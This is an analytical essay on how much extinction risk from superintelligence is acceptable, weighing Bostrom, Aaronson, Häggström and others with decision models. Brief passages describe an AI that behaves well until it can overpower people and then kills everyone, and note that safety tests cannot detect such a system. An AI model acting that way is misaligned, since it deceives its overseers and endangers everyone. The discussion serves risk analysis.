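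If AI is coming anyway and carries a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the same planner with logarithmic utility would also give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk. In an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, that sacrifice would set living standards back by only about seven years.

The acceptable risk also depends on when extinction would happen. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI might behave well at first and kill everyone later. In their main case, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because a 3 percent discount rate gives almost no weight to anything that far away. Few people who worry about extinction would endorse that. The same planner would reject a 0.3 percent risk of extinction today, so these choices reflect the discount rate more than any considered view about humanity's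 survival.

### From one player to eight billion

All these thresholds apply to a person weighing their own risk against their own prize. A company that launches a dangerous system also makes that choice for everyone else, which the formula doesn't justify.

The highest risk of death a person should accept varies, even among people with the same utility function. With a risk aversion of 2, an average American should refuse any risk above 14.3 percent in return for wealth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 29 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 7 percent. Jones also concludes that poorer people have more reason to gamble on much higher living standards. When the reward is longer life, older people should accept more risk. If AI added 40 years to every life, a person with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 83 percent, and a person with 60 years left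 only 40 percent. A limit low enough for the most cautious person would rule out most of the gambles in this section.

The formula also assumes that the people who bear the risk receive the reward. If AI made the average person ten times richer but nearly all the gains went to a small minority, most people's threshold would be close to zero.

Pratt and Zeckhauser get from private choices to public ones by asking what people would agree to before they knew how rich they would be or how much risk they would face. This deals with some of the differences, since everyone at that point has the same prospects. But they use the method to decide how a government should spend money on protecting lives, and they deliberately leave out what people's survival is worth to others. Many people would refuse, for their children's sake, a gamble they would otherwise accept. Jones's planner likewise treats a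 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 percent of the population, and Jones concedes that someone who rejects this equivalence may want stricter limits.

In practice a few executives and politicians would make the decision. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to take existential risks, and Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that AI entrepreneurs "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". But the formula implies that such people should be unusually cautious if they want only money. A founder who already consumes a hundred times the American average, and has a risk aversion of 2, should refuse any risk above 0.14 percent for more wealth. Founders who go ahead at 10 percent must value money very differently or want something else, such as a longer life or a place in history. They may also believe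 that the danger will exist whether they build the system or not. A risk worth taking for them may be far higher than the public says it would accept.

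## Is developing AI more like risky surgery than Russian roulette?

A danger that people already face is a reason to accept worse odds in a gamble only if winning would remove that danger. Nick Bostrom thinks that successful AI development would do this for ordinary death. He compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, they gain many years in better health. A sensible patient would compare the risk of the operation with the risk of going home without it, rather than refuse just because the operation is dangerous.

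Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

Russian roulette is a bad idea partly because the reward is trivial and there is a safe alternative. Under the surgery analogy, neither is true of AI development. But the heart patient has months to live, while the average person has about 40 years. If the patient has six months left and stands to gain ten years, the operation raises their life expectancy at any risk below 95 percent. Most people alive today are more like a healthy person considering preventive surgery that no surgeon has ever performed. They will also die eventually without it, but they have much less reason to hurry. A heart surgeon can also tell the patient how many earlier patients died during the operation,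 while AI development has no such record.

### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent comes from a model in which humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. He gets the 40 years that people have left without it by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. With it, they live another 1,400 years, unless the launch kills everyone immediately. If *x* is the probability of that, launching raises life expectancy when

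(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent

The 1,400-year figure is based on the assumption that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at about 0.07 percent a year, the level for healthy people in their early twenties. If the risk is the same every year, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. People would still die of accidents, violence and the occasional illness, and half would die within about 970 years.

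The result hardly depends on the exact figure. At the ends of Bostrom's range, a yearly risk of 0.05 percent gives a lifespan of 2,000 years and a threshold of 98 percent, while 0.08 percent gives 1,250 years and 96.8 percent. When a LessWrong commenter called the figure arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". He said he wanted to show that developing AI raises life expectancy even at quite high levels of risk, because some opponents of AI had claimed or insinuated the opposite.

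The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m1 is the risk after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. Never launching is worth q0/m0 quality-adjusted years, while launching is worth q1/m1 with probability 1 − x, and the formula compares the two. Bostrom calculates the highest acceptable risk for two lifespans:

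| Remaining years if AI succeeds | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1 percent | 98.6 percent | 99.7 percent |
| 60 | 33.3 percent | 66.7 percent | 93.3 percent |

In the second row, AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because aging itself proves too hard to treat. The threshold falls to 33.3 percent, which is still twice the risk of one pull of the trigger.

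The formula assumes that life after a launch would be worth living. A LessWrong commenter objected that the model leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, such as a few people controlling the AI and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. If such outcomes are possible, longer lives could make a launch worse, because the misery would last longer.

### Discounting, diminishing value and priority for the worse off

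Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that every year counts equally. With a discount rate ρ on future years, the threshold becomes

x < 1 − q0 × (m1 + ρ) / (q1 × (m0 + ρ))

If future years are discounted at 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years count as 33 and the 40 years as 18, so the threshold drops from 97 to 44 percent. At a 5 percent discount rate, it drops to 32 percent.

Even the 44 percent threshold is probably too high. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the actual number. Assuming too many deaths in the near future doesn't affect the result without discounting, where only the average lifespan matters, but with discounting it undervalues life without AI. For someone certain to live exactly 40 more years, the threshold at a 3 percent discount rate is 28 percent.

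Extra years may also lose value as a life gets longer. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He represents this with the same kind of utility function that economists use for wealth, and takes its curvature, 0.26, from research on how people value length of life. The next table combines this adjustment with discounting. Bostrom reports results only for selected levels of risk, but his formulas give these thresholds:

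| Adjustments | AI gives 1,400 years | AI gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | 33 percent |
| 3 percent discounting | 44 percent | 15 percent |
| Discounting and diminishing value | 35 percent | 11 percent |
| Both, with life twice as good | 61 percent | 47 percent |

The lowest threshold is 11 percent, so these adjustments alone don't rule out a 5 percent risk.

A curvature of 0.26 is mild, though. Someone with this utility function would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which most people probably would not. If a person would accept at most a 5 percent risk for the same doubling, a function curved enough to fit that answer gives a threshold of 23 percent for a 1,400-year life, even without discounting. That is far below 97 percent but well above the 5 percent this person would accept to double their remaining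 years.

Giving more weight to benefits for people who are badly off has the opposite effect. Bostrom argues that it strengthens the case for speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait for better odds. Suppose one person has 5 years left, another has 70, and AI would add 20 years to each life. If their years count equally, the total rises from 75 to 115, and the highest acceptable risk is 35 percent. If the older person's years count double, it is 43 percent. The younger person's own interests justify a risk of no more than 22 percent, so giving priority to the older person exposes the younger one to a risk even further above that limit.

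The conclusion also depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer is no great benefit. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and concedes that it favors waiting, since the old would have little to gain and the young would have a normal lifespan to lose. He rejects it because he thinks people are put off by the illness and loneliness of old age rather than by the number of years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but little evidence of how valuable a five-hundredth year would be.

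### Decker's shorter argument

The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches a bolder conclusion with no arithmetic. If the only alternative were to stop AI entirely, he would develop AGI even at a substantial risk of extinction. He describes extinction as "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". His premises differ from Bostrom's:

| Question | Bostrom | Decker |
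|---|---|---|
| What would extinction cost people alive now? | Their remaining years, 40 on average | Little, since they will die anyway |
| Could anything else prevent death? | Possibly, and that would justify a longer wait | No, AGI is the only plausible way |
| Do possible future people count? | He leaves them out of this analysis | It is more responsible to care about people alive now |
| What should humanity do? | The model alone does not settle policy | Develop AGI |

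Decker's description of extinction also fits murder, since every murder brings forward a death that was already going to happen. That doesn't make murder unimportant, because the victim loses the years in between. Bostrom's model includes those lost years.

Decker also argues that death is the absence of experience, so it can't matter to the dead. But his case for AGI requires that gaining more experience by living forever is good, and if it is, losing experience by dying 40 years early is bad. A reader commented under the essay that if the interests of living people are the standard, changing when they die is "a really big deal".

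Decker thinks that people who object to risking other people's lives are inconsistent, because they do it themselves whenever they drive. He says that once they argue about how large a risk is acceptable, they have conceded that only consequences matter. This doesn't follow, because someone can hold that people may impose tiny risks on each other but not large ones, whatever the benefits.

His most testable claim is that everyone now alive would accept "some risk of death" in exchange for immortality, though "some" could mean anything from 0.01 percent to 50 percent. Häggström predicts nearly the opposite. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would not name even 1 percent and would think you were crazy to ask. Neither cites a survey. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that societies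 put little effort into extending lifespans, which favors Häggström. But people might show little interest in very long lives because they don't believe anyone can provide them.

### Would AI bring longer lives, and could medicine do it alone?

Even Häggström, a harsh critic of Bostrom's paper, agrees that the prospects for radical life extension would be excellent if someone built an aligned superintelligence. Readers who are less sure can include their doubt in the model. Let *s* be the probability that a successful AI gives people 1,400 years to live, rather than the 40 they have now. Without discounting, the threshold is 1 − 40/(40 + 1,360*s*).

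| Chance that successful AI brings 1,400-year lives | Threshold without discounting | Threshold with 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 97 percent | 44 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent | 28 percent |
| 10 percent | 77 percent | 7 percent |
| 1 percent | 25 percent | 0.8 percent |

Without discounting, a 1 percent chance of a very long life justifies a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. One LessWrong critic objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. If ten generations in a row had each taken a 25 percent risk, humanity would have had less than a 6 percent chance of surviving them all. One could answer that no earlier generation had a technology with even a 1 percent chance of ending aging. Still, a rule that would have justified such a series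 of gambles is a poor guide to humanity's long-term survival. Discounting avoids the problem, but it also gives much less weight to the long lives that make the gamble attractive.

The benefits must also reach nearly everyone. If only 3,000 billionaires lived to the age of 1,400, the average lifespan would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom considers how the timing of AI affects different groups, but sets aside most questions about who would receive its benefits.

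Ordinary medical progress might achieve some of the same gains more slowly, without superintelligence. This possibility raises the value of not launching and so lowers the threshold. If ordinary medicine had a 10 percent chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without AI would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 87 percent. With a 50 percent chance, the threshold would fall to 49 percent.

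Bostrom accepts the principle, writing that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. A LessWrong commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would change his conclusions considerably. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay AI, but that it has been slow so far and expensive treatments would be hard to distribute worldwide. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this progress.

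That last possibility is a problem for the surgery analogy. Another commenter called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy, because less general and less autonomous AI could also bring large benefits. A heart patient who might do well on medication would compare the operation with the medication, not with going untreated. Bostrom's go/no-go model includes no such option, so its thresholds are too high for anyone who thinks these alternatives are promising.

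### What people care about besides their own lifespan

Häggström was most struck by Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work on the enormous number of people who might live in the future helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He cares about future generations, and the model gives that preference no weight.

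Bostrom considers people's concern for each other. An old person may want to delay AI for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person may want to hurry it for the sake of a parent, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. This is plausible for the lifespans of living people. If you value your sister's years as much as your own, and AI would change her prospects in the same way as yours, both sides of the comparison double and the threshold stays the same. But the wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out, because extinction would defeat it for old and young alike.

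The model can include this wish. Suppose that someone values humanity's survival as much as *F* extra years of their own life, and that humanity would certainly survive without AI. If L0 and L1 are the person's remaining years without AI and with it, launching is worthwhile when

x < (L1 − L0) / (L1 + F)

If F is 40 years, the person cares about humanity's future as much as their own remaining life. The threshold then falls from 97 to 94 percent if AI brings 1,400-year lives, and from 33 to 20 percent if it adds 20 years. For the threshold to fall to 5 percent, F would have to be 25,800 years in the first case and 340 years in the second.

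So a modest concern for posterity isn't enough to make a 5 percent risk unacceptable, but an impersonal view easily is if humanity would otherwise last a long time. Someone who thinks billions of future lives matter as much as present ones will consider even 25,800 years a very low value for humanity's survival.

Häggström anticipates the reply that people are confused about what they want and would choose the long life if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject every form of it, but he rejects one that would offer people longer lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. (Whether developers would also need people's permission is a separate question.)

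### From a conditional result to advice

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But for readers who want a practical summary, he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. He bases it on further models in which the launch date can vary and safety improves over time.

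Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". If anyone attacks the recommendations as reckless, he says, Bostrom can answer that they are only the results of a calculation. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the one that includes future generations for later. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related complaint on LessWrong, predicting that people would cite the technically correct calculation to support a vague sense that faster is better.

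Something like this happened within days, when Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper in *Import AI 445* on 16 February 2026 under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading leaves out the assumption that only existing people count, though Clark may only have been summarizing Bostrom's view, and he added that slowing down near the end might make sense.

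Bostrom's wording encourages this reading. He opens the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted, by stating flatly that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", and mentions the person-affecting stance only in the next sentence. In his conclusion, he likewise calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this depends on whose interests count.

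On LessWrong, Bostrom agreed that people might well misuse the paper in the way Kulveit predicted. He said he had no particular talent for staying "on message" and that trying harder might remove whatever value his work had. The person-affecting stance is not his overall view. He compared it to one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where different ethical theories each have some influence over a decision. In a note above the LessWrong version, he urged readers not to fixate on the numbers and said the analysis from an impersonal perspective "might never get done".

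These are reasonable answers to the charge that he believes the model's conclusions without qualification. They don't answer Häggström's complaint about priorities, since policymakers who read the paper will find only one caucus's case. In the copy on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong copy, also labeled version 1.0, it only "becomes plausible". "Plausible" is easier to defend, because the claim depends on how dangerous AI is and what it would do for medicine.

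### One patient or eight billion

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside had already rejected a medical comparison in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argued that weighing AI's benefits against its dangers is unlike weighing a new drug's benefits against its side effects, because AI's risks are global rather than local. Since extinction is permanent, they wanted developers to proceed slowly until the existential risk was negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century.

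Bostrom could reply that aging is global too. A 0.001 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, about as many as ordinary causes produce in 11 hours. If only the number of deaths among existing people mattered, and AI would prevent ordinary deaths, waiting more than 11 hours to remove such a small risk would make no sense. The strict limit that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose therefore depends on valuing future generations, or on some other reason to treat extinction as worse than its death toll.

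But the difference between local and global risks matters even to someone who cares only about people alive today. Surgeons operate on one patient at a time, so if a new operation kills half of its patients, they find out after a handful of deaths and stop. Nearly everyone who might have had the operation is spared. With superintelligence, all eight billion people would undergo the first operation together, so nobody could wait to see how it went for others.

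The surgery analogy also leaves it unclear who the patient is. Every person eventually dies, but humanity continues because new people are born. If humanity is the patient, ordinary mortality can't justify the operation. The case for surgery would then have to rest on threats to the whole species, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and on whether AI would reduce them.

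## Could advanced AI lower humanity's other risks enough to offset its own?

If AI could prevent a war or pandemic that would otherwise end humanity, refusing to build it would also risk extinction, and people would have to compare the two risks. This argument doesn't rely on AI making anyone richer or longer-lived. It can also persuade someone who takes an impersonal view, because future generations lose just as much if a war ends humanity as if AI does.

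### Aaronson's 2 percent

The best-known threshold comes from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was working on safety at OpenAI when he proposed it. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

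By that definition, the 2 percent is the risk Aaronson would accept for knowledge rather than for safety. He says curiosity and wonder are a central part of his reasons, and his examples of what AI might provide include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a quantum theory of gravity. Later in the post, he says he had long been pessimistic about climate change, war and the survival of liberal democracy. He doesn't know whether AI can help with these dangers but wants to see what happens when people try it. Häggström merges the two arguments when he reports that Aaronson would accept a 2 percent risk because AI might rescue humanity from other threats.

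Aaronson also offers nuclear power as a warning against stopping a technology. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world by fighting it, but in his view they forced the world to rely on fossil fuels and so helped cause today's climate crisis. The example fairly shows that rejecting a technology can do harm its opponents didn't foresee. But no reactor meltdown could have killed everyone, so humanity would have survived a mistake in either direction.

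Some readers took the 2 percent for a forecast, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked why it was so low. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in March 2023 that he had stated a threshold, not an estimate. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century "way higher than 2%", and he thought AI had certainly not lowered it. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at a similar or perhaps higher level. On balance he favored going ahead, with extreme caution.

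If AI has a 2 percent chance of ending humanity and a 2 percent chance of saving it, the two cancel out, and the argument for going ahead has to come from AI's other benefits. Aaronson's 2 percent for AI refers to extinction, but his background figure of "way higher than 2%" seems to include disasters that some people survive, because he pictures the end of civilization with survivors huddled around a fire, arguing about how far AI was to blame.

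Häggström warns that if every company used such a threshold to allow itself a 2 percent risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Aaronson has since become much more alarmed, though he doesn't appear to have published a new threshold. In August 2026, in a post now in his blog's *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category* (2026), he asked whether he would even want the answers to the great mathematical problems if getting them destroyed mathematics as a human practice. In September, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that "the wild prophecies have come true" and conceded that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization. In October, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he urged his colleagues to press AI companies to pace their progress and work out alignment.

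AI has also delivered part of the prize already. Aaronson's November post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), mentions Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was on his 2023 list. Nobody needs to accept a further risk of extinction for answers AI has already supplied, so the remaining reward is smaller than it was in 2023.

### When to stop waiting

Aaronson reached his 2 percent by introspection, but a simple model can produce nearly the same number. Suppose something other than AI has a probability *h* of ending humanity each year. Launching superintelligence today would end humanity with probability *a*, and safety work reduces *a* at a proportional rate of *r* per year. A successful launch permanently removes every other danger. The only goal is to maximize humanity's chance of survival.

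Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, which adds r × a per year to the chance of success. It also gives some other disaster time to happen first. That costs h × (1 − a) per year, because an earlier disaster makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Humanity should wait as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and launch when they are equal:

r × a = h × (1 − a), which means a = h / (h + r)

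If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk falls by 5 percent a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.051, or about 2 percent. The table shows the result for other background risks, with the AI risk starting at 10 percent and falling at the same rate.

| Background risk per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Years of waiting | Chance of survival if launched now | Chance of survival after waiting |
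|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.2 percent | 78 | 90 percent | 99 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 33 | 90 percent | 95 percent |
| 1 percent | 16.7 percent | 0 | 90 percent | no reason to wait |

In the last row, the threshold equals the risk of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. If humanity faced a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, and winning the game would end that danger forever, humanity should play.

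The pace of safety work matters as much as the background risk. With a background risk of 0.1 percent, the threshold rises to 9 percent if AI risk falls by 1 percent a year, and drops to 1 percent if it falls by 10 percent a year. Slow progress on safety is therefore a reason to accept a more dangerous launch, since waiting achieves less. If progress stopped, launching would be justified under the model at any risk short of certain extinction, because a constant background risk would eventually cause extinction anyway.

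It is hard to say which row describes the real world. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and a species that faced even a 0.01 percent yearly risk of extinction would have had almost no chance of lasting that long. The yearly risk from natural dangers such as asteroids must therefore be lower, and any higher figure must come from recent, human-made dangers. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7 percent over the next century from everything except AI, or just under 0.08 percent a year. The threshold would then be about 1.5 percent, far below Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI itself.

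The model also shows why a government might launch too early. A government that fears losing a nuclear war may face a 1 percent yearly risk of its own destruction, even if humanity as a whole faces only 0.1 percent. If it cares only about its own survival, it will launch once the AI risk falls to 16.7 percent, instead of waiting for 2 percent. Better safety techniques could then make things worse. If a new technique cut the AI risk from 20 to 15 percent, the government would stop waiting and launch, even though the risk would be more than seven times what humanity should accept.

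### Would success end the other dangers?

The model's least plausible assumption is that a successful launch removes every other danger. A superintelligence might design vaccines quickly enough to stop any pandemic, but to prevent nuclear war forever, it or whoever controlled it would need power over every state's weapons. Many people would consider such concentrated power dangerous in itself.

To relax the assumption, suppose that a successful AI removes only a share *s* of the background risk and that the goal is for humanity to last as long as possible on average. The threshold then becomes

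a = s × h / (h + r)

If AI removes half the background risk, the threshold falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. If it removes a tenth, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. If AI adds to the background risk, *s* is negative and no launch is worthwhile, however safe the AI itself is.

Forecasters don't seem to expect *s* to be large this century. Subtracting AI risk from total risk in the figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel leaves a risk of about 5 percent by 2100, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. The subtraction is crude, and the figures include disasters well short of extinction. But if the experts expected powerful AI to make the world much safer from war and disease, the remaining risk should be lower under rapid progress than under slow progress.

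AI could also make other dangers worse. In 2023 Aaronson described critics who feared that later versions of GPT would help someone build a biological weapon or start a nuclear war. The mere prospect of superintelligence could cause conflict, because a state that expected a rival's system to make its own nuclear deterrent useless would have a reason to attack before the rival launched that system.

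Some of these dangers can strengthen the case for launching. Suppose existing AI systems make engineered pandemics easier and raise the yearly background risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. Waiting then becomes more dangerous, and if a superintelligence could stop the pandemics, the threshold rises from 2 to 16.7 percent. AI developers would have created much of the emergency that justifies the launch. The model omits the option of restricting the existing systems, which might reduce the same danger without the extinction risk of a launch.

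Most background dangers would also probably leave survivors. If the chance of a major war or pandemic is 1 percent each year, but only one such disaster in a hundred would kill everyone, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.01 percent. Someone who confuses the two figures will accept an AI risk of 16.7 percent when, under the model, they should accept only 0.2 percent. The risk of a war that killed a billion people would still be a strong reason to want protection, but such a war should be weighed by its death toll and the chance of recovery, not counted as extinction.

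### The time of perils

If human-made dangers are recent, they may also be temporary. That would undermine the model's conclusion that humanity should eventually launch superintelligence whatever the risk. Suppose these dangers fade as people learn to manage them, so that the total chance of anything other than AI ever ending humanity is 5 percent. Never building superintelligence would then give humanity a 95 percent chance of survival, which is better than a launch with a 10 percent risk of extinction.

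Some economists draw nearly the opposite lesson, that humanity should hurry through the dangerous period. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, models an economy that can direct research towards producing more goods or towards safety. Poor people want more goods, so at first production grows faster than safety and the risk rises. As people get richer, they value safety more, as in Jones's simpler model, so they spend more on it and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In Aschenbrenner's account, humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to pay for adequate protection. Faster growth increases the risk at first but improves the chance of surviving in the long run.

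Getting through the dangerous period faster can lower the total risk even if it raises the yearly risk. If humanity needs 200 years and faces a 0.1 percent risk each year, the total risk is 18 percent. If it needs only 100 years, the total is 9.5 percent, or 14 percent if hurrying raises the yearly risk by half. In this example, hurrying increases the total risk only if it more than doubles the yearly risk.

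Aschenbrenner gets the curve only for moderate values of the model's parameters, and only if people pay for safety as they grow richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an updated version, states further conditions. Its result is that "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technologies alike, typically increases total risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds danger.

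The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that wealth and danger are connected in the way the 2020 model requires. According to *Summary*, an account of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the model the best argument for a time of perils but objects that it treats consumption as the source of risk. The most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology instead, and without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to decline. The 2024 version partly answers this objection by accounting for the time humanity spends at each level of technology, but it still relies on a richer society to buy enough safety.

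Even if the theory is right, it gives little support to a race for superintelligence. AI companies are speeding up one of the most dangerous technologies, not all technologies equally, and safety research may not keep pace. The companies also don't compensate everyone else for the risk they impose on them, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner make an exception for this kind of policy failure. Moving faster reduces only the risks that build up year by year, like the risk of nuclear war. If the danger lies in the launch itself, launching ten years earlier doesn't lower a 5 percent risk, and it gives developers ten fewer years to reduce it.

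## Can developers take some of the risk now and stop later?

The models so far have mostly treated superintelligence as something that is either launched or not. In practice, developers release a series of increasingly capable AI systems, and Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may never be a single moment of launch. Developers could therefore answer their critics by saying that they can accept a small risk with each system, watch what happens, and stop if the danger turns out to be real. The critics reply that each release is another pull of the trigger.

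### Two percent, 35 times

Häggström argued against applying Aaronson's 2 percent threshold to each new model because the risk accumulates. If every release carries a separate 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which is 49 percent for 35 releases. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2 percent, the risk of each would have to be about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

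This arithmetic assumes that the risks are independent, as they are for a player who spins the cylinder before every pull. The risks from successive AI models aren't independent, because the models share training methods and whatever makes one safe probably helps make the next one safe too. Surviving one release is therefore some evidence about the safety of later ones.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that we live in a dangerous world, where each release has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a 90 percent chance that we live in a safe one, where no release does. The first release carries a 2 percent risk, as before. After *k* survivals, the probability that the world is dangerous has fallen to

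0.1 × 0.8^*k* / (0.1 × 0.8^*k* + 0.9)

After ten survivals this is 1.2 percent, so the eleventh release carries a risk of about 0.24 percent.

| Release | Total risk so far, if every release carries a separate 2 percent | Risk of this release, if the world may be dangerous | Total risk so far, if the world may be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| 5th | 10 percent | 0.9 percent | 7 percent |
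| 11th | 20 percent | 0.24 percent | 9 percent |
| 35th | 51 percent | 0.001 percent | 10 percent |

The total in the last column never exceeds 10 percent, however many models developers release, because there is a 90 percent chance that none of them is dangerous.

However, only people's justified estimate of the risk falls. In the dangerous world, the eleventh release is exactly as deadly as the first. Survival can also only lower that estimate. If failures kill everyone, anyone alive to check the record will find no failures, so the record can never give them a reason to stop, and they need some other kind of warning to stop in time.

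### A stronger model each time

A player in Russian roulette pulls the same trigger every time, but each new AI model is more capable than the last. If only a system strong enough to overpower people is dangerous, the fact that weaker systems were harmless is very little evidence that a stronger one will be safe, just as a shelf holding ten books doesn't show that it can hold eleven.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one of the next ten generations of AI will be the first capable of killing everyone, and will do so, with each generation equally likely to be the one. The first generation carries a 1 percent risk. If the first nine turn out to be harmless, the tenth carries a 1.1 percent risk, so people have learned almost nothing from surviving the first nine. If they had been certain from the start that one of the ten would be fatal, the risk would have climbed from 10 percent at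 the first generation to 100 percent at the last, as it does in Russian roulette when nobody spins the cylinder again between shots.

Both examples probably capture part of the risk. A fault in how companies train their models may well show up early as minor misbehavior, so for faults of that kind a clean record is reassuring. But a system that behaves well only until it can win would leave the same clean record. This second case matters more for extinction, because people can usually switch off a weak system that misbehaves. Häggström similarly argues that safety tests have seemed to work mainly because no model has yet been capable enough to seriously challenge them.

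Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a different part of the comparison, the fixed chance of disaster. He criticizes people who imagine AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He argues that developers and governments can change the odds, and that the right choices would make the risks very small.

He is right that the odds can change, but they can change in either direction. If the first release carries a 2 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 4 percent. If the risk falls by only a tenth each time, the total approaches 18 percent. If it rises by a tenth each time, because capabilities improve faster than safety, extinction becomes more likely than not by the sixteenth release. A developer who promises to take a little risk at a time therefore has to show that safety is improving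 faster than the models are becoming dangerous.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom's timing models ask how long people should let safety work continue before they launch. Each year of delay makes the launch less likely to kill everyone. But people also go on dying, at a rate of 2.5 percent a year in his simplest version, and whoever dies before the launch misses the 1,400-year life that it might have brought. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety outweighs these deaths. The two balance when the risk has fallen to

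p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

As before, *m0* and *m1* are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (2.5 and 0.07 percent), and *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers the danger. The rule closely resembles the one for background extinction risk, *h*/(*h* + *r*). It differs mainly in using each person's own 2.5 percent risk of death instead of humanity's far smaller risk of extinction, which makes people much less patient.

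The table gives some of Bostrom's delays, along with the risk at which his formula says to launch.

| Safety work lowers the risk by | Launch once the risk is at or below | Delay if the risk is now 5 percent | Delay if it is now 20 percent | Delay if it is now 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 69 percent | None | None | None |
| 10 percent a year | 19 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
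| 50 percent a year | 3.4 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent a year | 1 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

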